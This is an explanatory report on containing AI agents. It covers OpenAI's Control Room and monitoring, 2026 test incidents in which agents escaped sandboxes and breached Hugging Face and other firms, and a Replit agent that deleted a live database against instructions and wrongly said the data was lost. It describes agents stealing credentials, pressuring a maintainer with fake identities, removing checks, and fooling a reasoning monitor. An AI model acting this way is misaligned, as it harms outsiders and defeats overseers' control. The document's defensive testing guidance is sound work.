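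If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models until it is working again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule applied first to research on the most advanced models, and that OpenAI also checks for models running outside the system. Blocking everything is safe but can interrupt useful work. The office firm might block all refunds during a failure while still letting the agent draft replies.

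Queued actions can also cause trouble when a system restarts. On its status page, OpenAI described an outage that began after a protective mechanism paused some scheduling of computing capacity. Other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and knocked offline several of the programs that serve OpenAI's models. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. No misbehaving agent was involved, but the office firm could make the same mistake by restarting its agent with 200 old refund requests in the queue. The firm should discard or recheck those requests before restarting the agent.

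### Replaying the July breach

OpenAI also tested its expanded monitoring on the recorded activity from the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. According to Business Today, the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. With another 30 minutes for a decision and 35 seconds for the stop, OpenAI could have ended the run about 29 hours before the breach.

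These are OpenAI's own results, and the company already knew what had happened when it improved the monitoring. A replay also can't show whether tired staff would have believed the alert, or whether the agents would have acted differently under the new safeguards. Still, a replay is a practical test that other firms can copy. The office firm could add some wrong refunds to last month's log, run its alerts on it, and time how long an employee takes to order a stop. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR is due to assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

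### Coverage and the cost of monitoring

Before the July incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly the training and internal use of its most advanced models. In August it began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, the requirement covered every use with tools. By November, OpenAI said it monitored its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

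OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the *inference compute* (the computing used to run models) being monitored. The figure varies substantially between kinds of training and evaluation. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company did not state what share of its total compute it monitors, so the overall increase is unclear. If it monitored half of its inference, monitoring would add 10% to its total inference compute.

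The percentage may be different for deployers. Counting an office agent's refunds takes hardly any computing, but having another model read every email and reply could take much more. Staff may cost more than computing. If the agent works overnight, the firm needs someone on call or an automatic stop. A small firm could instead allow refunds only during office hours.

False alarms take up staff time and can lengthen the exposure window. Suppose 40 alerts arrive during an eight-hour day and each takes 15 minutes to check. That is ten hours of work, so a single reviewer ends the day two hours behind, and the alert for a real breach may sit unchecked behind false alarms. Raising the threshold for alerts shortens the queue but increases the chance of missing a breach. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs or how many false alarms led to a stop,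 which makes it hard to tell how disruptive the system is.

Monitoring also affects employees' privacy. Business Today reports that OpenAI monitors its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. An office agent's log could show that an employee asked about sick pay or drafted a complaint about a manager. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes analysing customers' content without giving its staff access to it, then discarding the content and keeping only narrowly defined signs of abuse. A firm could handle its employees' logs in a similar way, using software to scan them and letting people open a conversation only after an alert. But if it discards everything else immediately, it may lose the evidence it needs to explain a breach. Keeping the logs for a short period and recording everyone who opens them seems a reasonable compromise.

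### The harm of stopping midway

Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. If the office agent is stopped after sending a refund but before marking the order as refunded, it may pay the customer again when it restarts. Stopping it halfway through the payroll could leave some employees unpaid, and the firm may not know which ones.

Software can reduce this risk by giving each payment a unique number, so that the payment company ignores a repeated request. The firm can also prepare a *soft stop*, which lets the current action finish but allows no new ones, for use when an alert may be false. A *hard stop* cuts off the agent's access immediately, which is better when the current action may be harmful. Employees should have a way to finish urgent work, such as payroll, without the agent.

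A rough calculation can help the firm decide whether to stop the agent before or after reviewing an alert. Suppose one in five refund alerts is genuine, a misbehaving agent loses the firm £180 a minute, and a review takes 30 minutes. Leaving the agent running during the review has an expected cost of 0.2 × £180 × 30, or £1,080. If an unnecessary stop costs £300 in delayed replies and staff time, the firm should stop the agent first. If a stop could disrupt a £50,000 payroll, a soft stop after the current batch may be better. The firm should work this out before an incident, because the employee on duty may have only a few minutes to decide.

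## How containment has failed, and how companies test it

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests measured how well the models could hack, so the testers had given them targets and reduced the safeguards that normally block hacking. This left containment as the main protection for everyone outside the tests.

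### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in its own container and was not supposed to reach the internet. It installed software through a package service that OpenAI ran inside its research environment.

According to OpenAI's technical report, this design failed because the package service had previously unknown vulnerabilities, which the agents used to reach the internet from 8 July. Two agents also gained full control of the virtual machine beneath their containers. Once online, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level control of a computing cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied a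 few rows of a private dataset into a public one. The agents were looking for material that would help them solve the test.

OpenAI's own choices had weakened the boundary. It meant to keep the runs separate, but many of them shared one credential for the package service. Agents used the service to leave notes for one another, so an agent that found a way out could pass it on to the rest.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the package service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They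 rebuilt the service, closed the routes they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery on 19 July, eight days after the breach began. The next day, the two companies compared their findings and realised they were tracing the same stolen credentials.

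Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Its investigators wanted to use a language model to help reconstruct about 17,600 logged events, but the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so the team ran a freely downloadable model on its own hardware. A company that expects to use AI in an investigation should check in advance that its chosen model's safeguards allow the work.

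OpenAI stopped the test, removed the package service from the environment and moved the remaining work into small virtual machines. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model. It now requires two independent network barriers around high-risk work.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, which involved six runs. In August the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. All four took place in tests built by Irregular, an outside security firm.

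The intended boundary was simple: the test machines should have had no internet access, and Anthropic's prompt told Claude that they had none. In fact the connection was open. This was a misconfiguration, caused by a misunderstanding between the two companies, and the models did not need a software flaw to get out. Anthropic later summarised the damage:

| Model | Harm to outsiders | What the model did about signs that the target was real |
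|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
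| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It has since revised that view, but still believes none of them would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended.

The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July hadn't detected anything either.

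Evidence of the incidents was already in Anthropic's records, but the July search missed the fourth because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet use and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The company found no further cases as serious as the four.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then added a live monitor that looks for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

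Outside testers must now also follow new rules. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the access keys must be kept outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this setup before every evaluation. The prompt should say "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it can't. If the sandbox is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, whereas a false claim that the model has no internet access may lead it to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

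Anthropic also tested its monitors on records of the incidents. The live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the automatic reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's conclusion that the model was in a simulation. Network traffic records would have shown the connection regardless of the model's reasoning.

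### Meta and the shared testing firm

Meta's case had the same cause. According to CTV News, Meta said in early August 2026 that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models unintended internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who said that it changed the other company's internal systems. Irregular told reporters that the incident involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack.

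The Anthropic and Meta cases all involved tests with the same outside firm. Anthropic accepts that either side could have prevented its incidents by checking the internet connection before the tests began. A client that hires an outside tester should run that check itself, especially since a mistake in a shared supplier's set-up can affect several clients.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident even though every boundary it had set held. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models in July 2026. AISI kept the agents in virtual machines, separate from its other systems, but deliberately gave them internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. Across 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet,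 aimed at real people and organisations. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the exercise in real time, and is now adding some. It will also require a justification for internet access in each exercise instead of granting it by default.

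Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, or about one in 12. The share varied greatly between models:

- Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs, or 21%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 runs, or 3%
- The other five models: none of 44 runs

None of these figures is a rate for ordinary deployments. The agents' task was to attack something. They ran without the usual filters, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so its behaviour may account for several of the ten.

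Anthropic's July search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's figure was very different, but it also counted lesser actions and came from runs with different tasks and access. An office firm can't use either figure to estimate how often its own agent will misbehave.

### A deleted company database

An agent can do serious damage just by using the access it has, even when its task doesn't involve hacking. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. It still deleted the application's live database, which held records on roughly 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, but he was able to restore it.

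The agent had real access to the live database, and the only limit on deleting data was an instruction in the conversation. No software flaw was involved. Lemkin discovered the loss quickly because he was working with the agent at the time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically. If Replit had done this earlier, the same mistake would have destroyed only a test copy.

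### How much the tests say about business use

Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM, says coverage of the hacking tests overlooked how unusual they were. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* explains that researchers had given the models offensive goals and reduced their safeguards, so the conditions were very different from ordinary use. Karliner, writing in SC Media about what businesses can learn from the Hugging Face breach, also concedes that the test did not represent a typical company's deployment.

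OpenAI has evidence for this objection. In the same kind of hacking test, it found that a model's tendency to try to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This is the company's own result, from one kind of test, but it is a good reason not to expect an office agent to start attacking third parties.

Even if a model misbehaves 100 times less often in normal use than in tests, a company that uses agents heavily can still have a lot of incidents. If a model misbehaves in one of every 50 test sessions and one of every 5,000 normal ones, a company that runs 10,000 normal sessions a week would still average two incidents a week. The harm would depend on what the agents could access.

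The objection also does little to weaken the tests' findings about the boundaries. The models in Anthropic's first three incidents relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and services that required no login. OpenAI's agents found working credentials on the public internet. The machines in Irregular's tests had an open network path that nobody had checked. All these weaknesses are common in ordinary businesses. The office firm might have an old database key in a shared document, or a sandbox whose network block somebody switched off for an update and never restored.

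Karliner's company, Pillar Security, has also presented seven case studies of sandbox escapes in popular coding tools. In each, interaction between the restricted agent and trusted software outside the sandbox broke the intended boundary. Businesses use tools like these every day, so these cases are closer to their situation than a hacking test is.

Ordinary companies were also the victims in most of these incidents, so even a firm that runs no agents has reason to fix its passwords. IBM, which sells security products, reports that one in four malicious breaches in its 2026 study were AI-enabled, and that these cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

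The hacking tests are therefore a good guide to which boundaries a business should check, but they don't reliably predict how often a business agent will cross one.

### Attempting what each boundary forbids

The most direct way to check a limit is to try what it forbids and see whether the attempt succeeds. An engineer can do this from inside the sandbox, using the agent's own credentials and fake data. It is best to leave the model out at this stage. If the engineer asks the office agent to email the customer list to a stranger and the model refuses, the test doesn't show whether the mail server would have blocked the email.

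For the office agent, the tests might look like this:

| Limit | What the engineer attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Contact a website that isn't on the allowlist | The connection fails and an alert appears |
| Email | Send a message to a test address outside the customer database | The mail server refuses |
| Files | Open a file outside the shared folder, then edit the agent's settings | The sandbox refuses both |
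| Refunds | Request £501, then several small refunds that together exceed the daily total | The policy engine refuses the £501 and stops the small ones at the total |
| Credentials | Look for working keys inside the sandbox | The engineer finds only placeholders |
| Records | Delete a log entry using the agent's login | The logging system refuses |
| Stopping | Order a stop during a long job, then try the cancelled key | The job ends and the key no longer works |

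The network test takes minutes and would have exposed the open connections in Irregular's environments. The engineer should also measure how long each alert takes to reach a person, because an agent that has been refused can try something else before anyone knows.

Companies can also usefully test how an agent behaves when it can't do its job. Several of the 2026 incidents began with a task that was impossible or seemed to be. One of Anthropic's models couldn't reach its fictional target and looked for alternatives online, and OpenAI lists impossible tasks among the causes of the July breach. Karliner recommends testing what happens when a task gets blocked, a tool fails or untrusted text tries to redirect the agent. The office firm could ask for a chart from twelve spreadsheets and supply only eleven. A good agent would report the missing file, but a worse one might search other folders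 for it, and the firm would learn whether the sandbox allowed the search.

### Using a strong model as the attacker

The engineer's tests cover only the routes somebody thought of. To find others, Anthropic asks its outside testers to use the model they are about to evaluate. The model reviews the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally the whole test runs inside a second sandbox. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI used a similar approach during its September pause, and that its agents found weaknesses, which OpenAI says it then repaired.

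The attacking model should be at least as capable as the model the sandbox has to contain, since a weaker model may miss a gap that a stronger one will find. For the same reason, a passed test can go out of date when models become more capable, even if the sandbox hasn't changed. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

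Many deployers can't follow this advice fully, because the models they rent usually refuse to attack systems or the provider's filters block the attempt. A test is worthless if the attacking model refuses to try. These deployers can still run the scripted tests themselves and ask their sandbox supplier which models have attacked the product, for how long, and with what result.

A system can pass a containment test and still let agents escape. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 1%, since at that rate all 300 would fail about 5% of the time. An agent with a 1% chance of success that tried once in each of 10,000 sessions would get out about 100 times. Attempts by the same model also aren't fully independent, and short attempts may be poor evidence about long ones. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved between 10 and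 34 hours of active work, so 300 five-minute attempts would be a poor test of such runs.

### Repeating the tests after every change

Karliner advises companies to repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change a model, tool, connection or permission. OpenAI is moving towards continuous testing by its own agents because, it says, gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which looks relevant to security.

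In early July, OpenAI's responders fixed the flaws they had found in the package service and resumed the tests within two days. Agents then got out through a different flaw in the same service. If OpenAI had first had a model as strong as those in the tests attack the whole rebuilt environment, it might have found that flaw before the agents did.

The office firm could run the scripted tests automatically every night and save the slower, model-led tests for upgrades. It should run both before it gives the agent any new access. Karliner wants deployment and every later expansion to depend on evidence that the limits, alerts and shutdown work. This is a demanding rule for a small firm, but seven short scripts would cost it much less than losing its customer list.

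### Scoring a sandbox

Products sold as sandboxes vary enormously, which makes it hard to compare them or to know what to test. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026 and still under community review, tries to give them comparable scores. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes how it works. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4:

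- **0:** nothing enforces the limit.
- **1:** the agent's code can ignore the limit, as with a setting that merely asks programs to use a proxy.
- **2:** software enforces the limit and code inside the sandbox can't bypass it, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- **3:** the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it is applied.
- **4:** the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox, as when a virtual machine has no network device.

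Suppose the sales manager's chart agent runs in a container that somebody set up in a hurry. On a plain reading of the scale, it might score as follows:

| Layer | Set-up | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | Ordinary container | 3 |
| 2. Resource limits | The kernel caps memory and processor time | 3 |
| 3. Files | The container can see only the spreadsheets and an output folder | 3 |
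| 4. Network | A setting asks programs to use a filtering proxy | 1 |
| 5. Credentials | The container holds a working database password | 0 |
| 6. Actions | A policy engine outside the container checks tool calls | 2 |
| 7. Records | A gateway outside the container keeps the log | 2 |

Under the taxonomy, data theft is addressed only if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. This set-up fails on the network and credential layers, because a program could bypass the proxy and send the password anywhere. Drawing the chart requires neither the network nor the database, so the firm can remove the container's access to both, which raises those two layers to 4. That is a much better use of time than replacing the container with a virtual machine, which would only raise the first layer from 3 to 4.

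Strength measures how hard a limit is to bypass, not whether it is the right limit. In the Claude Cowork leak, for instance, the proxy correctly enforced a rule that was too broad. The taxonomy scores granularity separately, from 0 to 3, which may capture some of the difference between a strong limit and the right one.

Because no product covers every layer well, the taxonomy suggests combining several and taking the highest score at each layer. This can overstate how well a set-up contains an agent if there is more than one way out. If the agent's code runs in a virtual machine with no network but a connector on the host can reach any website, the highest network score is 4, but data can leave through the connector. In such cases the lowest score is safer to use.

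Coder's chief executive points out two gaps. No layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as stopping the agent or replacing its credentials. The seventh layer scores whether records exist and how well they resist tampering, but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. Both gaps mattered in July, when OpenAI took eight days to discover the breach despite having monitoring. A firm can fill these gaps by measuring how quickly its alerts reach a person and how quickly it can stop an agent.

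The published scores also call for caution, because the taxonomy's compilers inferred nearly all of them from documentation instead of testing the 26 products. They mark which scores are unverified and supply a program that checks a real sandbox against its claimed score. For now, the taxonomy is more useful as a checklist of seven layers than as a ranking of products.

The chief executive tried to score OpenAI's test environment from public statements, but could assess only some of the layers. He gave the network a 2 and credentials a 0 or 1, and argued that the incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox. OpenAI's account supports him on the network and the shared credential. But agents also took control of the virtual machine beneath their containers, so better network rules alone would not have made the environment secure.

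## How containment and alignment divide the work

Alignment makes harmful attempts rarer. Containment stops some of the attempts that still occur and limits the damage from those that get through. A company deciding how much it needs of each can start with a simple model:

expected yearly harm = *a* × *f* × *d*

Here *a* is the number of harmful attempts a year, *f* is the chance that the boundary fails to block an attempt, and *d* is the average damage when it fails. An attempt is any action that would cause harm if nothing blocked it. The agent may have misread a request, followed a hostile email or taken a forbidden shortcut to finish its task.

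Suppose the office agent makes 50 harmful attempts a year, the boundary fails 2% of the time, and each failure costs £20,000. The firm should expect one failure and a loss of £20,000 a year. The table compares this with some other cases, all with invented numbers:

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance the boundary fails | Damage per failure | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 2% | £20,000 | £20,000 |
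| Better-aligned model | 5 | 2% | £20,000 | £2,000 |
| Stronger boundary | 50 | 0.2% | £20,000 | £2,000 |
| Both improvements | 5 | 0.2% | £20,000 | £200 |
| More capable model, original boundary | 5 | 40% | £20,000 | £40,000 |

If alignment and containment each cut the expected harm tenfold, together they cut it a hundredfold. This is the arithmetic behind *defence in depth*, the practice of using several layers of protection so that a company doesn't depend on any one of them. But it assumes that changing one layer doesn't affect the others.

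That assumption fails in the last row. The more capable model makes a tenth as many attempts but gets past the boundary in 40% of them, so the expected loss doubles. This could happen if most of the old model's attempts were blunders that any rule would stop, such as writing to a mistyped address. Anthropic found that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, so the attempts that remain may be the ones most likely to succeed.

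An upgrade reduces expected harm only if attempts fall by a larger factor than the chance of failure rises. In this example, attempts fell tenfold, so expected harm would have stayed the same if the boundary had failed 20% of the time.

The two factors also need different tests. Watching a model do ordinary work gives evidence about how often it makes harmful attempts. To learn how often the boundary fails, testers have to make the model try to cross it, because a model that never tries to leave its sandbox doesn't test the sandbox.

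### When attempts and gaps coincide

Attempts can also be more common at times when the boundary is weak. Suppose the office agent performs 10,000 tasks a year, and during 100 of them a service it needs is broken. The agent can't do its job in the usual way, so it is more likely to look for another. Meanwhile, an engineer has loosened the network rules to make the repair. With invented numbers again:

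| | Tasks | Chance of an attempt | Chance the boundary fails | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 9,900 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| During repairs | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Across all 10,000 tasks, the average chance of an attempt is about 0.2%, and the average chance that the boundary would fail is about 1.5%. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate of 0.3 breaches a year. The correct figure is 5.1, about 17 times as high, and nearly all of the breaches happen during repairs. The firm could prevent most of them by switching the agent off while the engineer works.

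Different layers of protection can fail for the same reason. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Mythos 5 kept concluding that a real target was part of a simulation, and a monitor that later read its reasoning accepted that conclusion. Suppose a model goes wrong in 10% of cases and a monitor misses 10% of errors. Errors then go undetected in 1% of cases if the failures are independent, but in 10% if the same false belief causes both failures every time.

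Many copies of an agent may also rely on the same boundary. If a company runs 1,000 agents, each with an independent 1% chance of a breach in a year, it should expect about ten breaches that year. If the agents instead share a gateway, with a 1% chance that one of them finds a flaw that works for all, the company will usually have no breaches but occasionally have 1,000. The average is ten in both cases, but 1,000 breaches may ruin a company that could survive ten.

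scenarica, an investor newsletter, uses this difference to argue against relying on containment. A model's bad habits produce a stream of mostly small incidents that people can notice and correct, whereas a working attack on a shared safeguard succeeds everywhere at once. scenarica acknowledges the objection that alignment failures are correlated too, since companies train their models on similar data with similar methods. The objection is even stronger for copies of a single model, because an email that fools one office agent will probably fool the others. A company with many agents can reduce the danger by giving them separate credentials and capping their combined spending.

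### Harm through permitted actions

Containment can't prevent harm that an agent does while staying within its permissions. If the office agent wrongly tells a customer that a kettle is safe to use outdoors, containment won't block the reply, because it goes to an approved address through an approved mail server. If the agent pays a false invoice for less than the payment limit, the policy engine will allow the payment.

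The model needs an extra term for these losses. Suppose the agent makes 200 wrong refunds a year, each for £40 and within the rules. The firm loses £8,000 even if its boundary never fails. A lower refund limit might reduce the size of each loss, but the firm would need a better AI model or more human checks to reduce the number of mistakes.

Alignment doesn't prevent all of these mistakes either. An aligned model may still lack the information that the kettle is unsafe outdoors. A firm that depends on the agent's advice therefore has to test the agent's accuracy as well as its alignment.

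OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives an example from programming. By default, Codex can write to most of the project's folder and read most files on the computer, but has no network access. Within these limits, it could still put malicious code into a software package stored in the project, and the developer's editor might later run that package outside the sandbox. OpenAI therefore relies on the sandbox to limit what commands can access, and on training and alignment to make the model use that access as the user intends.

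Tighter limits on what an AI agent can read or change would prevent some harm but also stop useful work. A coding agent, for example, has to change a project's files to write code. OpenAI also lets Codex read files outside the project because many programming tools need them, even though some of those files may contain access keys.

Even a completely isolated system can do harm through people who trust its output. If a model with no network access writes a faulty payroll program and a firm installs it, employees receive the wrong pay.

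### What alignment leaves uncertain

Anthropic describes defences in the model as shaping what an agent tends to do, not what it is able to do. The prompt injection figures it published in May 2026 illustrate this. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 attempts, with the attacker able to learn from earlier failures, the success rate was around 5–6%.

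At these rates, if 1,000 strangers each sent the office agent one hostile email, about one would succeed. If each made 100 adaptive attempts, 50 to 60 would succeed. Because an attacker can easily send more emails, the firm should plan for the higher figure where the agent has access to something valuable.

(If each of 100 attempts had an independent 0.1% chance, 9.5% of attackers would succeed. The lower reported figure may mean that successes were concentrated in a few weak cases. Rounding could also explain it, since a 0.06% chance per attempt gives about 5.8% after 100.)

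These results are for one model on one benchmark, so a firm should look for results on the model it rents. They also don't cover every kind of injection. In the phishing exercise, for example, Claude followed harmful instructions that an employee had pasted in.

It is hard to estimate how often a model will misbehave in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three methods, each with different weaknesses.

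Fixed tests check for known failures, such as bypassing an explicit refusal or misleading a user about an obstacle. A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The tests can therefore help a company choose between two models, but may not give a reliable number of attempts for the harm calculation.

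Observing real work avoids some of the artificial features of a test. It has revealed failures that a test designer might not imagine. For example, one agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. But rare failures may take a long time to appear. Safeguards that block actions also limit what OpenAI can learn about how the model would behave without them, so good containment can make alignment harder to measure.

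In OpenAI's third method, AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. Some models invented replacement records without telling the user. The search shows that these failures are possible, but not how often they would happen in an office, because the agents choose situations likely to produce them.

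### Whether containment can hold a far more capable system

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers systems far more capable than any person. One group of methods, which he called *capability control*, includes confining a system, limiting its abilities, and installing tripwires that shut it down if it shows signs of danger. The other, *motivation selection*, shapes the system's goals. He regarded capability control as a temporary help at best, because people will eventually have to rely on such a system's goals unless they intend to keep it confined permanently.

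In January 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the industry was discussing alignment before it had solved containment, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*. He described containment as setting boundaries on a system and restricting its agency, and argued that alignment amounts to "asking nicely" without enforceable limits.

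This order makes sense for an ordinary deployer like the office firm, which can cap the agent's payments today but can't retrain the model it rents.

The argument is less helpful for a system that nobody knows how to contain. In September 2026, according to Financial Express, Suleyman said that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity would be harder than any challenge people had faced. If containment must come first and isn't yet possible, companies shouldn't build such a system yet. Suleyman prefers AI that solves problems in particular fields, such as medicine. He calls a system that improves itself, sets its own goals and operates independently of people "the anti-goal".

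The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation, is more pessimistic. Its *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI won't stop at human ability, because computers can work much faster than brains, hold more in working memory and gain computing power when people add chips. MIRI expects a superintelligent system to pursue goals, and thinks they would very likely be the wrong ones. It believes that building such a system with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction, and that avoiding this requires an aggressive policy response.

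On this view, containment offers little protection. People can close only the gaps that they or their tools can find, and a far more capable system might find others. The chance of the boundary failing would approach 100%, and there would be no useful limit on the possible damage, so safety would depend on the system never making a harmful attempt.

A defender of containment can argue that some limits don't depend on outwitting the system. A computer without a network device can't open a network connection, however clever its software. But people would build an AI on such a computer to use its answers, and it could influence them through those answers.

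In August 2026, OpenAI said it expected models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, which would let its safeguards grow stronger along with the systems they restrain. It is plausible that models could do this for one task, finding flaws in a sandbox. But relying on models for defence also makes containment depend on alignment, because a defending model that secretly left a gap would be worse than no defender.

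OpenAI's leaders don't regard alignment as sufficient for such systems either. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, think even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They propose limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, and these limits could change as safety techniques improve. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first such threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow.

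### The undecidability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues went further in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), which uses a result from the mathematics of computing to argue that certain containment is impossible. In simplified form, the argument has these steps:

1. Suppose a company had a perfect checker. Given any program and its input, the checker would always finish and correctly report whether running the program would harm people.
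2. Take any program that does no harm itself, and call it *T*. Write a new program that runs *T* and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when *T* finishes.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* ever finishes.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this correctly for every program. The perfect checker therefore can't exist.

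The proof shows that no method can correctly predict for every possible program whether it will cause harm, but a company can restrict a program's access without predicting its behaviour. An operating system can end any program after ten minutes, even though nobody can always tell whether a program will finish. A mail server can block messages to every address that isn't on an allowlist, whatever the agent writes. A checker can also reject any program it can't verify, although this means rejecting some safe ones.

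The argument is more relevant to harm through permitted actions. The firm has to predict what a customer will do with a piece of advice to know whether it will harm them, and no access rule removes that problem. But the proof shows only that no method can judge every case, and a firm can still judge many ordinary cases well enough.

The more practical worry for a company is that it will build a restriction incorrectly. The agents in the July breach got out through software flaws, and no theorem implies that those flaws were unavoidable.

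### OpenAI's four layers and three stages

OpenAI doesn't choose between containment and alignment. In August 2026 it described its approach as three safeguards: monitoring, alignment and security. By November, OpenAI had divided its protections into four layers. 日本時事新聞 explains what each does, and each mainly affects a different part of the harm model:

| Layer | What it does | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
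| Alignment | Makes the model behave as its developers intend | Fewer harmful attempts |
| Security and sandboxing | Limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach | Fewer successful attempts, and less damage |
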